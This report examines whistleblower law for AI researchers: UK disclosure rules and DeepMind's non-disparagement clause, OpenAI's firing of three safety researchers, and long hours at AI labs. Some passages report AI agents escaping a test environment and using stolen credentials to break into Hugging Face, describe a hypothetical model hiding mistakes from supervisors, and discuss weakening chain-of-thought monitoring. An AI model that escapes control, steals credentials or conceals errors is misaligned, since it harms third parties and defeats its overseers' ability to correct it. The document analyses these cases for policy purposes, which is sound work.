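Google can't use the clause to prevent a protected disclosure. As Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes, British law protects some reports of wrongdoing or danger, including reports by former workers, but not all public criticism. The rules are in Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament added in 1998.

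The first requirement concerns the subject. A worker must disclose information that she reasonably believes tends to show at least one of the following:

- a crime
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to someone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

Parliament added sexual harassment to the list in 2025. The event may be in the past, under way or likely to happen, and it may take place abroad. The worker can be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable.

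The health and safety category matters most for AI because it applies even when nobody has broken a law. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the American signatories of the Right to Warn letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

The word "likely" could still exclude many warnings about AI. In *Kraus v Penta* (2004), an employment appeal tribunal took it to mean more probable than not. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance that a model will help someone cause mass deaths does not think those deaths are likely. She could argue that the act refers to people being endangered, not harmed, and that a 5 per cent chance of mass deaths already endangers them. This is a good argument, but a tribunal might not accept it.

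The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this test in 2013, mainly to exclude purely private disputes about a worker's own contract. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that even a complaint about lost commission could pass. A manager had alleged that his employer misstated its accounts, which reduced his commission and that of about 100 colleagues. Relevant factors include how many people the wrongdoing affects, how seriously it affects them, and who is responsible. A warning about a dangerous model with millions of users should pass easily.

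What else the worker must show depends on whom she tells.

| Recipient | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Her employer, or a lawyer she asks for advice | None |
| A regulator on the official list | She reasonably believes that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that what she says is substantially true |
| The press or the public | She reasonably believes that what she says is substantially true, she is not acting for personal gain, she has one of three accepted reasons for going public, and it is reasonable to do so |
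| The press or the public, if the matter is exceptionally serious | The same, but without needing one of the three reasons |

The accepted reasons for going public are that she has already told her employer or a listed regulator, that she reasonably expects retaliation if she tells either, or that no listed regulator covers the matter and she reasonably expects her employer to hide or destroy the evidence. To decide whether going public was reasonable, a tribunal considers whom she told, how serious the problem was, whether it was continuing, and what the employer did about any earlier report.

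Researchers can get legal protection more easily for telling a regulator than for going public, because a regulator can check a claim and keep trade secrets confidential, whereas publication can't be undone. But most bodies on the official list have specific remits, such as the Health and Safety Executive for workplace dangers and the Information Commissioner for personal data. Britain has no general regulator for frontier AI, so a researcher who finds that a model deceives its users may not know which body to tell. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters within another listed body's remit.

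If a disclosure meets these conditions, section 43J voids any term in an agreement between worker and employer to the extent that it would prevent the disclosure. The rest of the clause remains in force. This applies to both NDAs and non-disparagement clauses, including those in contracts that people signed years ago. Employers do not have to tell staff about this limit, whereas California's employers had to tell staff about void non-competes. A researcher who reads only her contract could therefore think she has promised far more than the law allows.

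### Three things a researcher might want to say

Suppose that Google is about to let a hospital use one of its models to control drug pumps. Ines, who still works at DeepMind, has test results in which the model sometimes orders a fatal dose. Her managers refuse to delay the trial, and two days before it starts she gives the results to a newspaper. The disclosure should be protected because she has evidence of a danger to patients, has already told her employer, and has little time to do anything else. This is particularly so if she leaves out details of how Google trained the model. If she had gone straight to the newspaper, she could have argued that the danger was exceptionally serious.

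Now suppose the model is months from release, and in 6 of 200 tests it hid a mistake from its supervisors. Other laboratories and the public would benefit from knowing this. But nobody outside the company is using the model, so Ines would struggle to show that it is likely to endanger anyone. She might instead argue that Google is breaching a legal obligation. Foreign law counts, so a breach of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, could be enough. If Google is complying with the law and studying the problem, her disclosure probably isn't protected.

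Even if Google deleted the non-disparagement clause, Ines could not freely publish the finding, because her duty of confidentiality also covers it. If the finding qualifies for protection, reporting it through Google's internal channels first would give her one of the accepted reasons for going public later. But a prompt and serious response from Google would make it harder for her to show that going public was reasonable.

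Finally, suppose that Ines writes in a newspaper that it is wrong for Google to sell AI to armed forces. This is a moral opinion about a publicly known contract. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a protected disclosure must contain enough specific facts to tend to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Her article contains no such facts, so section 43J does not help her. Confidentiality doesn't cover the article, so the non-disparagement clause is the main contractual obstacle to publishing it.

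If she added facts, the answer could change. Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) reports Liguori as saying that an outside consultancy and people inside Google warned the company that Nimbus could facilitate human rights violations. Someone who reasonably believed that such facts showed a crime or a breach of a legal obligation could claim protection, if she also met the conditions for going public. She would have to be careful with the Pentagon deal, because a disclosure does not qualify for protection if making it is a crime, as revealing classified details might be.

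### What the clause can silence

The whistleblowing rules therefore leave Google free to forbid moral objections, harsh opinions based on public information, and worries about AI dangers that are too speculative to count as likely. Google would still struggle to enforce the ban. Under the Human Rights Act 1998 and *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004), a company seeking to block publication before a trial must normally show that it will probably win at trial. This is harder than the first step in non-compete cases, which is to show that there is a serious question to try. To win substantial damages, Google would have to prove that the criticism cost it money, and one engineer's opinion is unlikely to have a measurable effect on a company worth trillions of dollars.

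Judges sometimes enforce promises of silence. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped a newspaper from publishing allegations of misconduct covered by NDAs. The court gave weight to the independent legal advice that the people who signed had received. Someone who signs a standard contract on joining DeepMind may have had no such advice, so Google's case would probably be weaker.

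The clause may also deter people from making statements that the law protects, because they can't be confident of meeting every condition. Suppose a lawyer tells Ines that she has an 80 per cent chance of satisfying a tribunal on each of four points: that her information tends to show a danger, that she reasonably believed it to be substantially true, that she had an accepted reason for going public, and that doing so was reasonable. If the points are independent, she has only a 41 per cent chance of succeeding on all four. If she tells only her employer, she has to establish just the first. A cautious researcher therefore has good reason to raise the matter only internally.

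On 21 October the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote on X that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and the use of AI in war because of their contracts. Nobody has counted how many kept quiet for that reason. Liguori urged others to speak and told Ette Media that the limits people perceive differ from the real ones. She is right about warnings of danger, which many staff could probably give more freely than they think. But British law gives the least protection to moral criticism like much of hers, so colleagues who followed her example would be relying mainly on Google's assurance.

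Parliament may soon limit NDAs further. In late November Andy Burnham said he would let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone they choose, even if they had signed an NDA, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, asked him to also protect people in technology companies with concerns about AI. She has experience of such a clause herself. In 2025 an American arbitrator temporarily ordered her to stop promoting her memoir about the company, a memoir that Meta disputes. Burnham's proposal would not help a DeepMind researcher who wanted to criticise a military contract or an unsafe model, unless she was also a victim of crime or harassment. By early December Google had not announced any change to the contracts its existing staff had signed.

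## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and the laws on whistleblowing

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

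The dispute concerns confidentiality rather than criticism. Nearly everyone at an AI company has promised to keep its information secret, and the company can enforce that promise simply by dismissing them. Whistleblowing laws limit this power only in some cases, depending on who makes the report, what it is about and who receives it.

### What each side says

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records of the incident. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI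 so that safety work can catch up.

The dismissals became public on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, the researchers published a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The table combines that letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), with each researcher's posts on X.

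| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed |
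| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and she reported the accident within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him its reason only orally and without details. All three denied being the source of a September article in The Information about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They called the rumour mistaken and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

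OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had dismissed the researchers after a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

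OpenAI did not publicly link its decision to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, as Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. That conflicts with Korbak's account of what he heard in private, although both sides could be describing the same messages. A researcher might see a message to METR as part of an investigation, while his employer sees it as an unauthorised disclosure. Wang and OpenAI seem to agree that she opened an email meant for someone else, but they disagree over whether that justified dismissal. OpenAI has not published the specific acts it objected to, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished a serious leak, a minor breach or inconvenient safety work.

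Later reports added a possible motive for the investigation. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

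Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but people who handle sensitive information also use them as a precaution. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what was or wasn't shared.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but unlike a subpoena, the letter does not oblige OpenAI to answer.

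### How an unclear rule deters people

In their letter, the researchers complained mainly about the effect on their former colleagues. If OpenAI could dismiss people for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The risk from an unclear rule grows with each outside contact. If a researcher exchanges messages with outside evaluators 50 times a year, and each exchange carries an independent 0.5 per cent chance that her employer will later call it a breach, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one of that year's exchanges will be called a breach. She could stop writing to the evaluators, or she could reduce the risk by asking a lawyer to approve every message, but waiting for approval would make an urgent investigation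 much slower.

OpenAI told its staff in a memo that it "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Such a memo helps only if staff believe it and know which channels they are allowed to use. The researchers are well placed to know that their former colleagues were afraid, but they have an interest in showing that their dismissals did harm. Nobody has published a count of employees who stopped talking to evaluators or withheld an objection.

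### Where confidentiality ends and protection begins

Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. OpenAI therefore did not need to prove a breach of confidentiality before it dismissed the three researchers. A dismissal is unlawful only if it was for a reason the law forbids, such as retaliation for a protected disclosure.

An employee's good intentions do not turn a leak into a protected disclosure. The laws in this table each protect a narrower act.

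| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A lawsuit, a temporary court order and legal fees |
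| SEC Rule 21F-17 and the Dodd-Frank Act | Any individual for the rule; people who have reported to the SEC for protection from retaliation | A possible violation of securities law | The SEC | Penalties for the company; the job back and double back pay for the employee |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity | Any individual, including contractors | A suspected violation of any law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | A defence against trade secret claims |
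| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or people in the company with authority over the matter | The job back, double back pay and damages |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees and some contractors | A breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | The job back, lost pay and possible punitive damages |
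| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | A breach of state or federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | A government agency, a supervisor or board member, or certain people at a contractual partner | The job back, lost pay and other damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | The company, a competent authority or, under conditions, the public | Compensation and protection under national law |

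### California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

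The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes some very serious harms. If a medical model recommended the wrong dose through an ordinary error and 200 patients died, the case would not fit any of the three categories. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in separate conversations, the harms would probably not count as a single incident. A cyberattack likely to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold for deaths, even if an employee were almost certain it would happen.

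The Hugging Face break-in is closer to the dangers legislators had in mind, because agents evaded control and attacked a computer system. It did not kill 50 people, but the law covers future risk as well as past harm. An employee could argue that a more capable model that failed in the same way might attack a hospital network or a power grid. She would need evidence connecting the incident to a specific danger of that size.

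SB 53 also protects employees who report that a company has broken the act itself, and this protection may be easier to use. The act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids it from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. An employee who reports that her managers skipped a test required by the framework does not have to show that anyone is likely to die. Her protection depends on what the company promised, because a vague framework leaves her with fewer breaches to report.

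SB 53's special protection covers only staff whose work includes critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by accident may not qualify. It also excludes contractors. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects all employees who report a suspected breach of law to the government or to a manager. But it has an exception that allows employers to act against people who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

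Korbak, Wang and Balesni all worked on AI safety, so they could argue that SB 53 covered them. They would struggle to argue that it protected messages to METR or Redwood, which are not on its list of recipients. The researchers would have a better claim if they had reported a qualifying danger to managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. It could meet that standard by proving a serious leak, but would have more difficulty if it could cite only a vague loss of trust.

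### Federal protection for reports to the government

SEC Rule 21F-17, the basis of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements, prohibits anyone from obstructing reports to the SEC. A company, even a privately owned one, can break the rule by enforcing or threatening to enforce an NDA. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards. A fine of that size would be very small for a frontier AI company, though an investigation might worry its investors more.

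A dismissed employee can seek her job back under the Dodd-Frank Act, though not under the rule. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the Act's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells her manager first, as many companies ask, can therefore lose her job before she qualifies for that protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports of fraud against shareholders, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities.

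An AI danger becomes a securities matter only if the company may have misled investors. If executives tell investors that every model passes a safety test, a researcher who knows that one failed has something to report to the SEC. The same failed test may not concern the SEC if executives have said nothing about testing.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act addresses the documents a researcher might need as evidence. She is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for giving a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in confidence, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include it in court papers filed under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality contracts. An employer that omits it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the act.

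The immunity does not stop a company from firing the researcher, and it may not defeat a claim that she broke her NDA. It also does not excuse unlawful access to files. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts let the company's lawsuit continue because it was too early to tell whether he had taken them solely to report a violation. A researcher who copies an entire project folder to prove that one test failed would have the same difficulty getting a lawsuit thrown out early.

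Senator Charles Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill some of these gaps, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. The proposal, which has not become law, would cover contractors, protect internal reports and stop employers from making people waive their rights in advance. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide within 180 days, sue in federal court. Most importantly, the act would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if that failure broke no other law.

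### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports but, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. In some ways section 740 is better for them than SB 53's protections would be, because it covers every employee, not just safety staff, and sets no minimum number of deaths that a danger must threaten. Employees must usually try to tell their employer before they go to a public body, except in certain cases, such as an imminent and serious danger.

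Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can find a problem without an employee having to risk her job by reporting it. But an audit happens only once a year and an auditor may not know which records to ask for, so employees could still be the first to notice a problem.

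The state's general Whistleblower Act also has an unusual provision that can protect a report to a supervisor at an organisation under contract with the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer about it. The wording could cover an AI evaluator hired by a developer, though legislators probably did not have evaluators in mind. Few staff at the leading American laboratories could use this protection, because most of them work in California.

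Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive's protections to people who report breaches of the act. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, so a failure to assess a danger can itself be a breach. For this protection, an employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true.

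She may go straight to a competent authority, and the European AI Office opened a confidential online channel for reports in November 2025. She may normally go public only if she has first reported to an authority and received no adequate response in time. She can skip that step if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem. If her employer dismisses her after she makes a report, it has to prove that it had another reason.

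A researcher in Dublin can use these rules against an American company's Irish subsidiary. A colleague in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same evidence, but she would have trouble getting a European court to reverse a dismissal in California.

### The same report to three recipients

Suppose Ines now does safety work for a frontier company and discovers that it released a model without a test its published framework requires. The law where she works obliges the company to follow that framework. This table shows how each law would treat her report if it applied to her.

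| Law | Her manager | A regulator | An independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected | Protected if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Not protected |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Not protected | Protected at the SEC if investors may have been misled | Not protected |
| Trade secret immunity | Not relevant | Protected from trade secret claims, but not from dismissal | Probably not protected |
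| Proposed federal act | Protected if the company ignored a substantial danger | The same | Not protected |
| New York's general law | Protected | Protected, usually after she tries to tell her employer | Not protected |
| Illinois's general law | Protected | Protected | Possibly protected if the evaluator has a contract with the company |
| EU directive | Protected | Protected | Protected only if the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel, or if she meets the conditions for going public |

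Reporting a concern to a manager carries little risk to trade secrets, and the manager may be able to fix the problem the same day. California's Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that the state's general whistleblower law protects such a report even if the manager already knew of the problem. But this protection does not ensure that anyone acts on the report. Casar and his colleagues wrote, citing The New York Times, that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

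Unlike a manager, a regulator can demand documents from the company and impose penalties on it, but it may lack people who can interpret test results from an unreleased model. The California attorney general's office, for example, has far more experience with fraud and consumer law than with signs of deception in a model's reasoning.

An evaluator such as METR has that expertise, but most of these laws give an employee no right to approach it. She is protected only if the company permits the contact, and the company can later interpret its permission narrowly. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An outside evaluator does little to change this if the employees who work with it can be fired for telling it too much.

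Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients, provided they meet security standards and keep trade secrets confidential. A company might object that an evaluator also works with its competitors and could accidentally pass on a useful idea. Limiting the protection to evidence of danger would reduce that risk, though this would be harder when the danger comes from the model's design.

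### Dangers that break no law

The researchers' letter gives a good example of a danger that is legal. Many models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read these steps for signs that a model plans to deceive them or cheat on a task. Korbak and colleagues warned that this ability to monitor frontier models is getting worse, and urged companies not to adopt designs that weaken it further while they depend on it for safety.

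If Ines learned that her company's next model would do most of its reasoning in a form people can't read, she might consider this the company's most dangerous decision yet. No American law specifically forbids such a model. Without a suspected violation, the trade secret immunity would not apply and California's general law would not help her. The SEC would have no obvious interest unless the company had told investors otherwise. Under SB 53, she would have to show a specific and substantial danger, and the company could reply that she had not identified a particular disaster.

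New York, Illinois and the proposed federal act do not require a violation, but they also use the words "substantial and specific", as does the federal law that protects civil servants. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Ines warns of serious harm, but her case that it is likely or will happen soon is weak. A court that applied the same approach to an AI company might find her fear too speculative.

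A fixed threshold can also rank dangers oddly. A 1 per cent chance of an incident that kills 10,000 people implies 100 deaths on average, while a 90 per cent chance of one that kills 40 implies 36. SB 53 excludes the smaller incident, however likely it is. The larger incident would meet the threshold for deaths, but a researcher who reported it might fail to persuade a judge that a 1 per cent chance was a material risk.

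A reasonable argument for requiring whistleblowers to report something specific is that AI researchers disagree widely about which designs are dangerous. If the law protected every sincere worry, any worried researcher could override a confidentiality agreement. Lawmakers could partly address this by varying the standard with the recipient, as British law does, and accepting weaker evidence for a confidential report to a regulator than for a disclosure to a newspaper.

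### What is known about companies' reporting channels

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, examined seven AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. A company that shows its policy only to staff may still have a good one, but researchers can't compare it with other employers' policies before accepting a job, and outsiders can't check whether it allows reports about dangers that break no law. It is harder to measure how many employees trust a policy than whether it has been published.

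OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" in June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. These channels were voluntary, but since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to let safety staff report anonymously, send the employee who reported monthly updates on the investigation, and tell the company's directors and officers about reports at least quarterly. Frontier developers must also inform these employees of their rights.

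It is much less clear whether employees know about the channels or would use them. Anonymity may offer little protection to an employee who reports a test result that only two people saw. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists anonymous surveys among the possible signs of a healthy attitude to risk. Such a survey could ask staff whether they know where to report a concern and feel comfortable doing so.

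A survey of 400 randomly chosen employees would be enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share who know the reporting channels. The survey should report results for safety staff separately, because a high average could hide low awareness on the team where it matters most. It should also ask what people believe they can legally tell a regulator, since someone may know the hotline number and still think her NDA forbids her from calling the government.

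SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from 2027. The number of reports will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that companies are behaving well, that staff are afraid to report, or that their concerns do not meet the law's threshold.

### The employers' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to control what information gets out, since a description of a model's design can help competitors and details of an unpatched weakness can help hackers. The Hugging Face investigation concerned a real attack, so its records may have contained information that another attacker could use. Before the dismissals, police had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal. No published evidence connects the three researchers to that case,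 but the case helps explain why OpenAI might have become less tolerant of informal messages about sensitive work.

An employee also has only some of the relevant information, so she may remove the details she considers sensitive but leave in one that a specialist at a rival company could combine with other information. OpenAI can fairly argue that she should not make that judgement alone, and that it cannot give people access to its most valuable secrets if it does not trust them. In its October statement, reported by ABC News, the company said its work requires "a high degree of trust".

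OpenAI may have had reasons not to explain the dismissals in public, since a full account could have revealed the information it was trying to protect or led to a defamation lawsuit. These reasons do not explain why it would withhold the details from the researchers themselves, as Korbak says it did, because they already knew what they had sent.

Security is a strong reason not to post a model's design on the internet, but a much weaker reason not to give a regulator the results of a failed test in confidence. With outside evaluators, a company can reduce the conflict by writing rules in advance about what they may see, on which computers, and who may talk to them. This would protect the company's secrets as well as an employee like Korbak, who could point to the rules.

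On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators access like that of an employee. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the researchers' fear that it would use their dismissals to end its relationship with METR has not come true. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot programme falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had offered.

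## Long working hours at AI companies

A researcher at the end of a 90-hour week may be less likely to notice a danger, and so less likely to report it. Some AI companies tell applicants that they expect very long hours. At others, managers encourage long hours or staff choose to work them. Studies of factory workers and doctors give some idea of how such hours affect people's work.

### What companies ask for and what staff report

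Two start-ups that do not train frontier models have advertised jobs with long hours. Rilla, a New York company that sells AI systems for monitoring sales staff, tells people in its job advertisements not to apply unless they are excited about "working ~70 hrs/week in person", according to the BBC. Sonatic advertised a job that required staff to be on site seven days a week and came with free housing, according to Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025).

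Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, set long hours for people who had already taken jobs at Windsurf, a rival it bought in July 2025. It soon cut 30 Windsurf staff. *Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff*, by Mascarenhas and Huang, reports that it then offered the remaining 200 or so nine months' salary to leave. According to Entrepreneur, those who stayed would have to work at least six days or 80 hours a week, and they had until 10 August to choose.

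According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, wrote that the company has an "extreme performance culture" and tells candidates so during hiring. He acknowledged that Windsurf's staff had not expected to join Cognition. The buyout was worth $150,000 to an engineer earning $200,000 a year. If she stayed at that salary and doubled her week from 40 hours to 80, her hourly pay would fall from about $96 to $48.

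In a February 2025 memo to staff who work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, co-founder Sergey Brin called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" and advised people to be in the office at least every weekday, according to Fortune (2025). AIwire's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks in AGI Race* (2025) reports that he also warned that people who work much longer can burn out or lose creativity. He complained about a small number who did the bare minimum. Employees could ignore his recommendations without breaking their contracts, but they might worry about their next performance reviews.

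Most of the evidence from the largest laboratories comes from interviews. In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week (reproduced in JL, 2025, *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks*). Many said the work had worn them down and kept them from family and friends, but they also said repeatedly that they chose it. Some start-ups had written an expectation of more than 80 hours into employment contracts. The big companies mostly did not need to, because competition and curiosity kept people at work.

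Employees who spoke to the BBC in 2026 described more pressure from management. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports their accounts of weeks-long development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic that took more than 90 hours a week. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff recalled working at least 70 hours most weeks, as well as "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden dismissal. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC.

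Less is known about working hours at xAI. In 2022, Elon Musk told Twitter's staff to commit to an "extremely hardcore" culture or leave with severance pay, according to Fortune. Twitter, by then renamed X, merged with xAI in 2025. The ultimatum is good evidence of what Musk expects, but it doesn't show how long xAI's researchers work in a typical week.

| Company | Weekly hours | What makes people work them |
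|---|---|---|
| Rilla | About 70 | A condition in the job advertisement |
| Cognition | 80 or more | An instruction to staff, with a buyout for those who refused |
| Google's Gemini teams | 60 | A co-founder's recommendation |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | More than 90 in some sprints | Deadlines and, at OpenAI, fear of poor reviews, according to some staff |
| Top researchers at several large companies | 80 to 100 | Mostly their own choice, according to the researchers |

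### How common these hours are

Few AI start-ups mention long hours in their job advertisements. *The 996 Question*, a count by the job board Fast AI Startup Jobs, used a language model to search 28,406 vacancies open in August 2026 and found that 4.7 per cent mentioned long hours, weekend work or an unusually intense pace. Fourteen companies placed more than half of the advertisements that mentioned such conditions. Among companies working on language models and generative AI, the share was 2.7 per cent.

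The count is a poor guide to actual hours. It includes any advertisement with the phrase "an intense pace", which could describe a 45-hour week, and misses companies that demand 80 hours without advertising it. The share falls to 1.9 per cent among the more mature start-ups, but the job board suggests that their lawyers and personnel departments may have removed the wording, which would not reduce the hours employees work.

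Spending records offer a more direct sign of weekend work. In *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025), the payments company Ramp compared restaurant and takeaway purchases on San Francisco companies' cards in the first eight months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. The share bought between noon and midnight on Saturdays rose clearly. New York had an increase about a quarter as large, mostly after 8 p.m. But the rise in San Francisco extended beyond technology companies, and the purchases do not show how many hours people worked.

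Two surveys from 2026 cover technology workers in general, and neither reports separate results for frontier AI companies. LeadDev (2026), which runs conferences for engineering managers, found that 35 per cent of software engineers were working more hours than a year earlier, up from 31 per cent in 2025. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026), a survey by a newsletter, the share of respondents with significant burnout rose from 44.7 to 55.7 per cent in a year. People who answer such surveys may be more worried about work than their colleagues.

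Segal and Rachitsky also found less burnout at the smallest companies and among founders, although start-ups are known for long hours. They suggest that founders cope better because they control their own work. If so, a 70-hour week may be easier for a founder than for an engineer whose manager sets her deadlines.

People who report extreme hours also tend to overestimate them. *The Overestimated Workweek Revisited* (Robinson et al., 2011) compared Americans' estimates of their working week with diaries of how they spent their time. Those who claimed 75 hours or more overestimated by about 25 hours on average. A researcher who reports a 90-hour week may therefore be working 65 or 70. Axios concludes that the most extreme hours appear limited to a small group of highly paid experts.

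### What working-time law allows

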